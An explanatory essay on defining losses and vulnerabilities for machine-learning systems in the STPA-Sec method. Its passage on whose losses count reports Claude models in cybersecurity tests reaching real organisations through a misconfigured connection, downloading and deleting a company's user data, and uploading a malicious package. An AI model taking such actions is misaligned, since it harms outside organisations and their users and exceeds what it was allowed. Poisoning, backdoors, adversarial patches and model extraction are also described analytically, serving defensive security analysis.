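# Defining security losses and vulnerabilities for machine-learning systems in STPA-Sec

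## How STPA-Sec works and what a machine-learning system adds

STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) is a method for finding how an attack on an engineered system could lead to serious harm. Analysts first list the outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as a death or a failed mission. They then work back to the states and commands that could produce those outcomes, and consider attackers only near the end. Young and Leveson (2013) proposed the method in *Systems thinking for safety and security* as a way to keep a system out of the vulnerable states that a threat can exploit.

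STPA-Sec extends STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which engineers have used mostly to prevent physical accidents. A system with a machine-learning model can have physical accidents too, but an outsider may also extract private records from the model, copy it, or corrupt what it learned. Fitting these events into the method takes some work because it was developed around physical equipment such as brakes and valves.

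### STAMP and the four steps

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older hazard analysis treats an accident as a chain of component failures. In STAMP, losses come from inadequate control of a system's behavior, which can happen even when every component works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. When the lander's legs deployed on schedule during the descent, the footpad sensors picked up the vibration and sent a momentary touchdown signal to the computer, which shut down the engines as specified. The craft hit the surface at about 50 miles per hour. No component had failed, but the design had nothing to keep the engines running until the craft was on the ground.

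Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook is the standard guide to the method, carry an aircraft's wheel brakes through all four steps.

In the first step, analysts define the purpose of the analysis. They list the losses, draw a boundary around what the designers can control, and name the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. For the brakes, one loss is death or injury. The matching hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, and a narrower version is that the aircraft slows too little after landing. Analysts reverse this narrower hazard to get the constraint that the aircraft must slow at a set rate within a set time of touchdown.

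The second step is to draw a diagram of control. For example, the flight crew arms an automatic brake controller, the controller commands the brakes, and signals about wheel speed and weight on the wheels travel back up. Each controller has a control algorithm, which is its rule for choosing commands, and a process model, which is its current estimate of the state of whatever it controls. An arrow means that a command or reading can pass, whether by wire or radio.

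Next the analysts take each command and look for contexts in which it would be unsafe. There are four ways this can happen:

- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires (no braking during the landing roll).
- It gives a command that causes a hazard (braking during a normal takeoff).
- It gives the right command too early, too late or out of order (braking several seconds after it was due).
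- It stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long (releasing the brakes while the aircraft is still fast).

The context matters because a command that was always unsafe would never have made it into the design.

The fourth step is to explain how an unsafe command could arise. Suppose the aircraft has landed and the controller does not brake. Its process model may still show the aircraft in the air because no touchdown signal arrived. The signal could be missing because the wheels are hydroplaning on a wet runway or because a sensor has failed. Analysts record each such explanation as a loss scenario. They also cover cases in which the controller issues the right command but it has no effect, for instance because an actuator fails.

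All of this is worst-case analysis. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even when a backup exists, since the backup may not work when it is needed. This suits security well because an attacker can choose to strike when the backup isn't working.

### Adding the attacker

STPA changes little when the concern is security. Leveson and Thomas state that the control diagram and the search for unsafe commands stay the same for safety, security or privacy. STPA-Sec practitioners speak of insecure control actions, and they call hazards "vulnerabilities", although most security specialists use that word for something narrower. The main addition is in the fourth step, where analysts also consider deliberate acts as causes. For every signal and command in a scenario, they ask whether an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or learn it.

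In the brake example, an adversary might fake a low wheel-speed reading, cut power to the sensor, or flood the network so that the brake command never arrives. The result is the same missing deceleration, and the same hazard, as on the wet runway. Thomas reproduces a version of the control loop in which Young marked further points of attack, including malicious controllers, malformed commands and unauthorized communication between controllers.

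Leveson, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, applies the same reasoning to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. The loss is damaged equipment. The hazardous state is a centrifuge spinning too fast, which results from an "increase speed" command when the centrifuge is already at its maximum. A controller would issue that command if its process model showed a speed lower than the actual one, whether because of a fault or sabotage. A mechanical limiter on the centrifuge would prevent the damage in either case.

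The example is favorable because speed is a physical quantity, the dangerous range is known, and a device without software can enforce the limit. How far the argument applies to other systems depends on whether designers can find equally clear constraints for them.

### Why start from losses

Ordinary security analysis tends to work in the opposite direction. Analysts estimate who might attack, with what motive and skill, trace the likely route in, and put barriers along it. The developers of STPA-Sec object that this defense is only as good as the estimate. Threats are numerous and keep changing, and a barrier designed for one attacker may not stop another. Preparing for the most capable attacker does not necessarily stop the rest, since an amateur can get in through a careless operating procedure.

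The list of unacceptable losses is short by comparison. Analysts can refine it one level at a time and trace each later entry back to a loss, which makes gaps easier for a reviewer to spot. The developers also argue that an attack differs from an accident in whether somebody meant it, which investigators may never learn. Designers have no control over the adversary's intentions but a good deal of control over the design, so the developers would rather focus on the design. Analysts still consider threats, but later, once they know which disruptions would matter.

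The developers also concede that nobody can prove such a list complete. No mathematical model covers an entire system and how it will operate, so human review can reduce omissions but never rule them out. Leveson and Thomas do call the four categories of unsafe control action provably complete, but that claim covers only the ways a given command can go wrong, not whether the analysts thought of every command, context and loss.

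In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) apply the approach to protecting an AI data center from losses caused by a nation-state. They reconsider basic design choices instead of adding security controls to a general-purpose data center. Their data center tolerates delay and intermittent availability, runs fixed software with no networking, restricts the physical material that comes in, and keeps very few people on site. These choices remove several routes of attack but also make the data center much less convenient.

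Comer and Young report that the approach aligned executives on a strategy in two days rather than two months, but they do not test whether the resulting design would withstand an attack. The assignment also named its attacker at the outset. Few organizations would accept a data center without networking unless they already had such a capable attacker in mind, so analysts seem to make some judgment about threats early, even when the method formally starts with losses.

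### How well the method has done against attackers

STPA-Sec's developers announced a formal comparison between the method and real red teams (groups that play the attacker) using traditional techniques such as attack trees, and expected to finish it by spring 2014. It is unclear whether the results were ever published. The comparison may be in a dissertation by Young, which Williams cites as forthcoming in 2015 in his slides applying STPA-Sec to port security.

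There is more evidence for STPA as a safety method, though much of it comes from its advocates. Leveson refers to hundreds of comparisons with older techniques, all favorable to STPA. In one, run by the Electric Power Research Institute, expert teams analyzed the design of a nuclear plant's safety system with several traditional methods, while two students spent two weeks analyzing it with STPA. The organizers then revealed that a plant with that design had already had a very serious event. Only the STPA analysis had included that scenario. This is an impressive result for accident analysis, but the event involved no adversary who could study the analysis and choose a way around it.

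The closest thing to a contest with attackers is a wargame from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a swarm of surveillance drones that guards the perimeter of a military base, with AI components that let one person supervise it. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defenses. A red team, with incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version of STPA-Sec to design attacks.

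Both teams listed the same four losses: life, equipment, the mission and sensitive information. Their hazard lists nearly matched, but the blue team missed one hazard, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. That omission, in a short exercise on a single system, supports the warning about completeness.

The red team came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the actual system. The blue team had failed to anticipate 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful. Three attempts to stop the drones from raising an alarm give the flavor:

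| Attack | Blue team's defense | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise intruders as friendly troops | Visual tags that identify friendly troops | Attack fails |
| Create ambiguous signals that draw the drone off its route | None | Attack succeeds |
| Put patterned patches on intruders so that the vision model misses them | Considered special training and input processing | Undecided without practical testing |

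The decoy succeeded without breaking anything, because the designers wanted the drone to investigate ambiguous signals. STAMP directs attention to this sort of flaw. The patch is harder to handle with a method that considers attackers only late in the analysis, because nobody could judge the defense without finding out how good a real patch would be.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders to anticipate attacks. Their results don't establish this, because no blue team played without the method. Anticipating 10 of 21 attacks might be far better than usual, or about the same. The two teams also shared a method, which may have led them to think alike and so raised the number of attacks anticipated.

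Results also depend on who does the analysis. The engineering body SAE now defines what counts as a compliant STPA in its standard J3307:2025. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit that used a worksheet based on this standard to examine a multi-year, government-funded effort to apply STPA to a high-consequence information system. Although the engineers were talented and experienced, the project was not producing the expected outcomes.

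### What a trained model adds

Walsh and colleagues describe three differences between AI and traditional software. AI systems take raw, high-dimensional inputs, such as camera images, where older software took structured fields. They use statistical models instead of explicit logic, and their knowledge comes from data instead of rules a programmer wrote. For a security analysis, it helps to separate five things that an attacker could damage, change or learn about.

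The training data are the records from which the model learned. They may be confidential, and anyone who can alter them can influence what the model learns. The weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a file that someone could copy. The learned behavior is how the model responds to inputs. It is listed separately because an attacker can imitate it without accessing the weights file. The query interface receives inputs and returns answers, and each answer reveals a little about the model and perhaps about its data. The larger system consists of the software, machines and people that act on the answers, and it is here that a wrong output can lead to a missed intruder or a collision.

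Five attacks on these parts come up throughout the subject:

- Membership inference is working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data.
- Training-data extraction is recovering the content of training records from a model.
- Model extraction is building a copy of a model, exact or approximate, from its answers to queries.
- Weight theft is taking the file of trained parameters itself.
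- Poisoning is altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants.

Poisoning fits fairly naturally into the four steps. If the model acts as a controller, its learned behavior serves as the control algorithm, and Leveson and Thomas already tell analysts to ask whether an adversary could introduce a flaw there. If the model interprets sensor data for another controller, as the drones' vision model does, poisoning becomes a cause of bad feedback. In both cases the analyst can trace the corruption to an insecure command and then to a loss, much as with the faked wheel speed.

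The other four attacks are harder to place, because someone can copy a model or identify a patient in its training data while every command the system issues remains correct. An analyst who looks only for bad commands could miss such an attack. The drone exercise suggests that this can happen in practice. Walsh and colleagues name poisoned training data as one of the attack surfaces that AI adds, yet their control diagram includes neither the training data nor the training process. The red team listed the loss of sensitive information first, but none of the 20 attacks named in the slides extracts training records or copies a model.

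## What counts as a loss

Both teams in the drone exercise included sensitive information in their lists of losses. It is unclear whether that entry covers a copied vision model or an outsider identifying a person in the training images. If nobody recognizes an outcome as a loss, it is left out of the analysis from the start.

### The definition and its rules

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as an outcome that involves something stakeholders value and that stakeholders find unacceptable. Their examples include death, property damage, pollution, a failed mission, a damaged reputation and the "loss or leak of sensitive information". The definition sets no minimum size and does not require physical damage.

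Analysts can list the losses in three steps. They first identify the stakeholders, such as users, producers, customers and operators. The stakeholders then state what they value or want to achieve. Finally, the analysts restate each value or goal as a loss. For example, the goal of generating electricity becomes "loss of power generation". Management, regulators or customers may decide which losses to include, and stakeholders can rank them. The ranking also applies to every hazard and scenario that traces back to those losses.

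Leveson and Thomas add four rules:

- A loss can be any outcome that any stakeholder finds unacceptable.
- A loss does not name an individual component or a specific cause, which rules out "brake failure" and "human error".
- A loss may involve things outside the designers' control.
- Analysts write down their assumptions, including any losses they have chosen to leave out.

The rule about components and causes matters most for machine learning. Leveson and Thomas, applying the same rule to hazards, explain that analysts who name a component-level cause too early restrict their search and overlook less obvious causes. If the list included "brake failure", they would look for ways the brakes could fail, and could miss the case in which the brakes work but receive no command.

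Some analysts of AI systems define a loss more broadly. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) count any disregard or violation of a stakeholder's value as a loss. They applied STPA to three AI systems and classified the losses as safety-critical, performance-related or sociotechnical. For an insulin pump controlled by a learning algorithm, they listed death or injury and loss of quality of life, efficiency and money. For image generators that artists use to make storyboards, they included loss of creativity, diversity and reputation.

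Only one of the 14 losses across the three systems concerns information: patient privacy, in a system that warns of sepsis in preterm infants. The insulin pump tailors doses to each patient, which presumably requires health data, yet its list has no privacy entry. None of the lists includes proprietary information either. These gaps are understandable because Rismani and colleagues were analyzing safety rather than security. But they show that even with a broad definition of loss, analysts have to raise information losses explicitly.

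### Hazards, assets and attackers' objectives

Security specialists have their own terms for what can go wrong, and analysts can easily copy these into a list of losses, where they don't belong.

Designers have more control over hazards than over losses. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the loss is the death of people nearby, which depends partly on the wind and on where the nearest city is. Engineers cannot change the wind, but they can prevent the plant from releasing radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. If the wind carries the material away from everyone, the hazard has still occurred, but nobody has died.

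A compromised asset is something worth protecting that an attacker has read, altered or disabled. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treats such attacks as harm to the AI system itself, for instance when someone extracts sensitive data or manipulates the system's parameters. In STPA, harm counts as a loss only if it reaches something a stakeholder values. If an intruder alters the weights of a model that nobody uses or cares about, the asset is compromised but there is no loss.

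The attacker's objective is a third thing again. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classify attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve. For models that make predictions, they distinguish three objectives:

- **Availability breakdown:** the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable access to the system, for example by poisoning its training data until it is useless.
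- **Integrity violation:** the attacker makes the model perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, for example by altering an input so that the model misclassifies it.
- **Privacy compromise:** the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information about the training data, the weights or the model's design. Both membership inference and model extraction fall under this heading.

For generative models they add misuse violations, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on harmful use.

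An analyst can't tell from these objectives what anyone stands to lose. An availability breakdown could inconvenience the users of a photo-sorting app or prevent a drone from reporting an intruder. An attack can also fall under more than one objective. In the taxonomy's part on generative models, prompt injection (feeding a model text that overrides its instructions) appears under all four.

Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the application, so an analyst using STPA-Sec needs the stakeholders' judgment. They also exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. The analyst still has to cover these failures, because an inaccurate model can cause the same losses as a sabotaged one.

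Vassilev and colleagues explain that machine-learning researchers tend to say "privacy" where other security specialists would say "confidentiality", so the word covers a company's secrets as well as personal data. An analyst who copies "privacy compromise" into the list of losses would combine a patient's interest in keeping a diagnosis secret with a company's interest in keeping its model weights secret. These should be separate entries because they have different stakeholders, who may rank them very differently.

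The table applies these distinctions to three attacks. The objectives follow the NIST taxonomy, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Attack | Attacker's objective | Compromised asset | Hazard | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders wear patterned patches that a drone's vision model misses | Integrity violation | The vision model's output | Intruders are inside the perimeter with no alarm | Death or injury, failed mission |
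| An outsider uses membership inference on a clinic's model | Privacy compromise | Secrecy of a training record | Outsiders can connect a named person with the clinic | The patient's privacy |
| A rival extracts a model from a paid service | Privacy compromise | Secrecy of the learned behavior | Outsiders can reproduce the service | The company's exclusive use of its technology |

### Is model theft a loss?

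Each step of the argument for excluding "model theft" from the list of losses is open to question. The argument is that, on a strict reading of the rules, a loss may not name a component, and a model is a component.

Despite the ban on components, a loss can name a thing that stakeholders value in itself. The two entries that Leveson and Thomas reject, "brake failure" and "human error", both explain how harm came about. One of their own sample losses is "Loss of or damage to vehicle", which the rule allows because the vehicle is the whole system and not one of its components. Drivers value brakes as a way to protect their lives and the car. A company may value a model itself, as an airline values an aircraft, so losing the model could count as a loss.

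Whether the model is a component depends on the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and one system can be part of a larger one. In a surveillance drone, the vision model is a component. For a company that trains a model and sells access to it, the model is closer to the finished product, although a strict analyst could count it as one part of a service that also includes servers, filters and billing software.

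The word "theft" is a bigger problem than "model" because it names a cause. If an employee publishes the weights by mistake, the company may be as badly off as if a rival had stolen them, but "model theft" does not cover an accidental release. The phrase therefore breaks the rule even if the model counts as the whole system.

A company can list the copying of its secret model weights as a loss, though the word may sound odd when the company still has the model. The definition of a loss also mentions leaks, and another of the sample losses is "loss of sensitive information", which surely includes weights that a company keeps secret.

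The three-step procedure gives nearly the same result. The company's owners are stakeholders who value being the only ones who can sell what the model does, and they would find losing that position unacceptable. The analysts can write "loss of exclusive control over proprietary technology", which names no component or cause. Weight theft, model extraction and employee carelessness then become loss scenarios in the fourth step of the analysis.

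An analyst who objects to "model theft" and a company that insists on it can probably both accept this wording, but it will not suit every model owner. The military base does not sell access to its drones' vision model. If an adversary copied that model, the main danger would be that they could test patterned patches on the copy until one worked. The copying would then be a step toward death or a failed mission, which are already listed as losses, so a separate entry for proprietary technology might add little.

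After rewording, the stakeholders still have to choose what counts as a loss. Suppose a rival has copied a company's model but has not used it. If they count the loss of exclusive control over the model, the loss happened when the rival made the copy. If they count only lost revenue, the loss has not happened yet, but the rival's possession of a copy is a dangerous state that could lead to it.

The choice of loss affects the design. Leveson and Thomas allow constraints that limit the damage after a hazard has occurred, such as requiring a chemical plant to detect and respond to a toxic release. If the company defines the loss as lost revenue, it could plan to limit the damage after a copy is made, for instance by detecting a rival service built on the copy and taking legal action. These measures come too late if the loss is defined as losing exclusive control, so nearly all the effort has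 to go into preventing the copy.

### Is any loss specific to AI?

"Loss of exclusive control over proprietary technology" could appear in the analysis of a chemical plant or a drug company, so it is unclear whether AI introduces any new losses.

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) examined 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, and identified 7 losses and 14 hazards. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the counterpart of STPA for investigating past accidents. Walsh and Schulker work at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which also ran the drone exercise.

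The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These occurred mainly with AI systems that move, but also with systems that support medical decisions. The usual hazard was a failure to keep a minimum separation. Leveson and Thomas's handbook uses the same hazard as its first example, for aircraft in flight. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common, mostly when a system imposed a sanction or withheld a benefit in a social, judicial or workplace decision.

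Walsh and Schulker conclude that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions, scenarios and solutions may be. In one of their cases, a health system used a model to choose patients for a program of extra care. The model automatically enrolled patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Its developers had trained it on past insurance claims to predict future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. But some groups underuse medical services, so their claims understated how ill they were. Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

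The hazard in this case is that the system does not enroll high-risk patients, and the loss is death or injury. An overworked clerk could cause the same hazard and loss. Only the explanation, that a model learned to predict the wrong quantity, is specific to machine learning. Walsh and Schulker list no other loss for the case, though a patient might well regard unequal treatment as a separate loss.

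The conclusion that losses are not AI-specific follows partly from the method, because analysts may not name components or causes in a loss. A description that leaves out the model and how it failed can contain very little that is specific to AI. The finding that a short list of losses covered 100 quite different incidents is more informative.

It is unclear how far that short list extends to information, because of how Walsh and Schulker selected the incidents. They used labels from a CSET taxonomy and kept incidents that involved an AI system and that annotators had labeled as a tangible harm or a near miss. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, define tangible harm as material harm that an observer can verify, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property. A near miss occurs when only luck or an unusual intervention prevents such harm. Privacy infringement,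 theft of intellectual property and damage to a company's reputation count as intangible.

This filter is unlikely to return a membership inference attack or a copied model. A few might get through, since Hoffmann and Frase note that intellectual property theft can lead to fines or damages, which are tangible. But if an attacker worked out whose records were in a clinic's training data and nobody lost money or was injured, the filter would remove the incident.

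Dropping the filter would not solve the problem. When Hoffmann and Frase wrote, annotators recorded three types of intangible harm in the database: harmful content, unequal treatment and violations of rights or democratic norms. Privacy violations had no category of their own. The taxonomy's definition of AI harm also requires a direct link to the AI's behavior. Hoffmann and Frase therefore do not count a case in Delhi where a driverless train hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes. By the same reasoning, the definition would seem to exclude the theft of a weights file copied from an ordinary server, since the model's behavior did not contribute to the theft.

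The AI Incident Database also has gaps. It relies mostly on English-language news, which overrepresents dramatic harms and misses attacks that victims never notice. It also contains few military cases. Its *CSETv1 Charts* assign 82 incidents to information and communication and only 2 to defense. The SEI study therefore provides almost no evidence on how common information losses are.

Its broader conclusion probably still holds. Leveson and Thomas listed leaks of sensitive information as a loss in their 2018 handbook, which mainly concerns vehicles and industrial plants. In *Odyssey*, a paper from the research organization MITRE, Winder, Jubinski and colleagues likewise argue that attacks on machine learning have consequences in the same few categories as attacks on other software. Learning that someone's record trained a clinic's model is much like finding their name in the clinic's appointment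 book, and copying a model is much like copying a secret formula, so in both cases AI has added a new way to cause a familiar kind of loss.

### Whose losses count

Any stakeholder can contribute a loss to the analysis, but someone has to decide who the stakeholders are. Users, producers, customers and operators deal with the system directly, but the people whose records trained it may not. A patient's record could help train a model that a hospital in another city uses years later, without the patient ever knowing.

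If the operator alone draws up the list of losses, the patient's privacy may appear only as "loss of reputation" or as a fine. A leak that never becomes public does not hurt the operator's reputation, but a stranger may still have learned the patient's diagnosis. The analysis covers such leaks only if the list includes privacy as a loss to the patient.

There is some evidence on what outsiders contribute. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* that STPA normally draws on insiders such as designers, managers and operators. They studied a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The tool applies rules based on written law and contains no trained model. Besides municipal staff, the researchers included staff from civil society organizations and from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates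 between citizens and the city. The participants annotated a map of the system, and the researchers then did the STPA analysis themselves.

The outsiders raised points missing from the city's public register of algorithms. One asked what would happen if a citizen's data were out of date. Another noted that the register described caseworkers as the final decision-makers but could not show the conditions in which they decided. The finished analysis includes three losses: denial of benefits, deterioration of the system's performance, and inability to contest a decision. Citizens bear the last of these, and a city could easily leave it off its own list. Deteriorating performance looks more like a hazard than a loss, since stakeholders would mind it only for the wrong decisions that follow.

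The study had only eight participants, none of them welfare applicants. It compared the outsiders' contributions with the register, so it doesn't show that a careful analysis by insiders would have missed the same problems.

Adding stakeholders can also create conflicts between losses. Citizens and their representatives need documentation to contest a decision, but de Troya and colleagues found that the register lacked supporting material such as error rates. A supplier worried about proprietary information may prefer to publish less, so ranking the losses means deciding whose interests come first.

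Other losses fall on people with no connection to the system. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company suffered both a leak and a loss of information.

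Another model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the model had no information about the vendor when it uploaded the package. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations affected by the incidents known at that point, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

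If analysts had applied STPA to these tests in advance, the obvious stakeholders would have been Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, and the obvious losses would have been misleading results or a leaked model. Anthropic observes that a test environment with only fictional scenarios may seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

The analysts could not have named the security vendor beforehand, but they did not need to. Leveson and Thomas's sample losses include damage to objects outside the vehicle, and the vehicle's designers do not need to know whose property it might hit. The analysts could similarly have listed "loss of or damage to data and systems outside the test". They would then have had to ask how a model might reach those systems, and an open internet connection would have been one of the first answers they considered.

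Analysts cannot consult everyone a system might harm, so they will sometimes leave out data subjects or bystanders. The rule about recording exclusions at least lets a reviewer or regulator challenge them. The people left out can seldom do this themselves, because they are unlikely to know the analysis exists.

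## What counts as a vulnerability

After listing the losses, analysts name the system states that could lead to them. These states are the vulnerabilities in STPA-Sec. The word has a different meaning in ordinary security practice, so two teams using different definitions could list the vulnerabilities of the same system and have no entry in common.

### Two meanings of the word

Leveson defines a vulnerability the same way as a hazard, as a system state that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. The definition does not include a flaw or an attacker.

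Ordinary security practice starts with flaws. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from the institute's publications. Most describe a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat could exploit or trigger. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each its own identifier. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability more narrowly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

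In the Stuxnet case, the system-level vulnerability Leveson identifies is that the centrifuges spin too fast. The CVE catalogue would instead list component weaknesses, the software bugs that let the worm spread. Fixing those bugs would not stop a faulty sensor from causing the same excess speed.

The literature does not always distinguish clearly between hazards and vulnerabilities. One of the NIST definitions of vulnerability is "the inability to withstand adversity", which could describe a whole system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They write that safety engineers use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability".

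Authors who use STPA-Sec also disagree. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, replace STPA's hazards with vulnerabilities, and their examples are mostly states of the whole system, such as a car whose doors an invalid user can control. But they define vulnerabilities as system weaknesses that may lead to losses "under external force", which excludes accidents. They also write that each loss scenario represents a system vulnerability. In one scenario, an attacker has modified an encryption algorithm, which is a possible cause of an invalid user gaining that kind of control. If "vulnerability" covers both the cause and the resulting state, a report that the designers have "controlled the vulnerability" could mean that they have prevented one cause of the dangerous state or all of them.

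### Testing candidate statements

Leveson and Thomas set three criteria for a hazard, which in STPA-Sec serve equally for a system-level vulnerability:

- It is a state or condition of the system, and not a component-level cause or a state of the environment.
- It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
- It is a state that the designers want to prevent.

They also ask that each statement name the system, the condition and the losses that could follow. It should avoid words such as "unsafe" and "unintended", because it is supposed to explain what "unsafe" means for this system. Reversing the statement gives the constraint, as in the brake example.

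Three statements that a security team might propose for a machine-learning system show how the criteria work.

**"The model memorizes records"** fails the first criterion whenever the model is one part of a larger system. Whether memorization contributes to a loss depends on the other parts. A hospital might show clinicians only a risk score, or it might let anyone on the internet question the model at length. Listing memorization also narrows the search, as "brake failure" does. Analysts would look for ways to make the model memorize less, and could overlook an application that puts one patient's file into another patient's conversation. The state to prevent is the service disclosing a confidential record to someone with no right to see it. Memorization is one of several causes of that state, which analysts examine in the fourth step.

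**"The model can be fooled by altered inputs."** This also names a component. Reversing it gives the constraint that altered inputs must never fool the model, which nobody knows how to satisfy. In *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023) found no learning algorithm that produces models that behave correctly on all such inputs. They count this as a vulnerability of the model because they use the ordinary security meaning of the word, a weakness of an asset. Since developers cannot remove it, the paper recommends controls elsewhere in the system, such as a program that restricts who can send the model inputs.

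STPA-Sec leads to the same advice by restating the vulnerability as a system state to prevent. For the surveillance drones, that state is the system raising no alarm while an intruder is inside the perimeter. Designers can address it with a second type of sensor or a human patrol, even if the vision model remains easy to fool. The restated vulnerability also covers alarms missed because of a dead battery or fog.

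**"The system discloses facts about people in its training data."** This statement describes the whole system, and in a bad enough environment the disclosure would harm someone's privacy. It comes closest to passing, but it is too broad to meet the third criterion. A model trained on hospital records may reveal that smokers have more lung disease, which is a fact about the people in the data and about smokers everywhere. The hospital probably built the model to find such patterns. The statement needs some limit on what the system may disclose about any one person.

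| Candidate | Rewritten statement | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorizes records | The service discloses a confidential record to someone with no right to see it | The service must disclose confidential records only to people with a right to see them |
| The model can be fooled by altered inputs | The surveillance system raises no alarm while an intruder is inside the perimeter | The system must raise an alarm whenever an intruder is inside the perimeter |
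| The system discloses facts about people in its training data | The system discloses more than a set amount about any one person in its training data | Disclosure about any one person must stay within the set amount |

The last row leaves the amount open, and filling it in is the hardest part of defining a vulnerability for a machine-learning system.

### Aircraft in flight

Leveson and Thomas use the third criterion to rule out "aircraft in flight" as a hazard. An aircraft in flight could crash under bad enough conditions, so the statement meets the other two criteria. But aircraft are built to fly, so flight is not a state that designers should prevent.

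Answering queries is the equivalent for a model. Each answer shows how the model responds to one input, and a rival could collect enough answers to build a copy. Answers may also reveal a little about the records used to train the model. "The system answers queries" therefore describes a system state that can lead to a loss, but preventing that state would mean switching the service off.

Aviation deals with this by setting a limit. The hazard in the handbook is that aircraft "violate minimum separation standards", so they may fly as long as they stay a stated distance apart. A vulnerability statement for a model can also set limits. The system may answer queries, but it must not reveal more than a stated amount about any person in its training data, or enough about its learned behavior for a rival to reproduce the service.

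"The system reveals too much" has the same defect as "unsafe", since it doesn't specify what counts as too much. A list of forbidden facts is better, and it may be enough for training-data extraction, where the question is whether the system has disclosed a particular diagnosis or address. A list works less well for membership inference. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain person's record was in the training data. One answer might raise that estimate to 51 percent, and a different model's answers might raise it to 99 percent. Few patients would object to the first and most would object to the second, so someone has to set a threshold between them.

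The limit also has to cover all the answers combined, because a cap on each answer does little if an outsider can ask a million questions or spread them across a hundred accounts. The definition calls for the worst-case environment, so the analysts have to assume that the outsider already knows a good deal. For example, a neighbor who knows a patient's date of admission might identify the patient from an answer that would mean nothing to a stranger.

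Air traffic controllers can see on radar how far apart two aircraft are, but the operator of a model can see only the queries, not what the person sending them has worked out or whether two accounts belong to the same person. The statement should therefore refer to what the system has released rather than to what outsiders know, which is partly beyond the designers' control. Statistical measures of leakage can express the limit as a number, but they cannot determine how large it should be.

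The stakeholders should choose the limit, and they will not all want the same number. A company worried about copies of its own model gains from each answer and bears the risk, so it can reasonably set that limit itself. When patient records are at risk, the operator gets most of the benefit of a generous limit and the patients bear most of the harm. There is a good case for giving patients or a regulator a say in that limit, just as aviation does not let an airline that wants to land more flights per hour decide the minimum distance between aircraft.

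### Should model flaws have identifiers?

Security organizations have been arguing since 2025 about whether a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards), a memorized record or a susceptibility to altered inputs should receive a CVE identifier, as a software bug does.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that AI models generally should not receive CVEs. NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model for an identifier to help users fix it. In almost all cases, it answers no to both. A model is still performing inference as designed when an attacker extracts its training data or copies it, and any model with unrestricted access is open to such attacks. NVIDIA places the flaw in the application that fails to control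 access, monitor queries or filter outputs.

NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database executes the commands as it should, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on. The comparison is weaker than it looks because programmers can reliably separate commands from data in a database query, but a language model takes both in as ordinary language. Some remedies also can't be added in the application. NVIDIA recommends differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result, as a system-level measure against leaks. Developers usually have to apply it during training, so a team that downloads a finished model cannot simply add it.

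NVIDIA allows one exception. If an attacker poisons the training data to plant a backdoor, the resulting weights are a distinct file that users can identify and replace, so an identifier may be useful.

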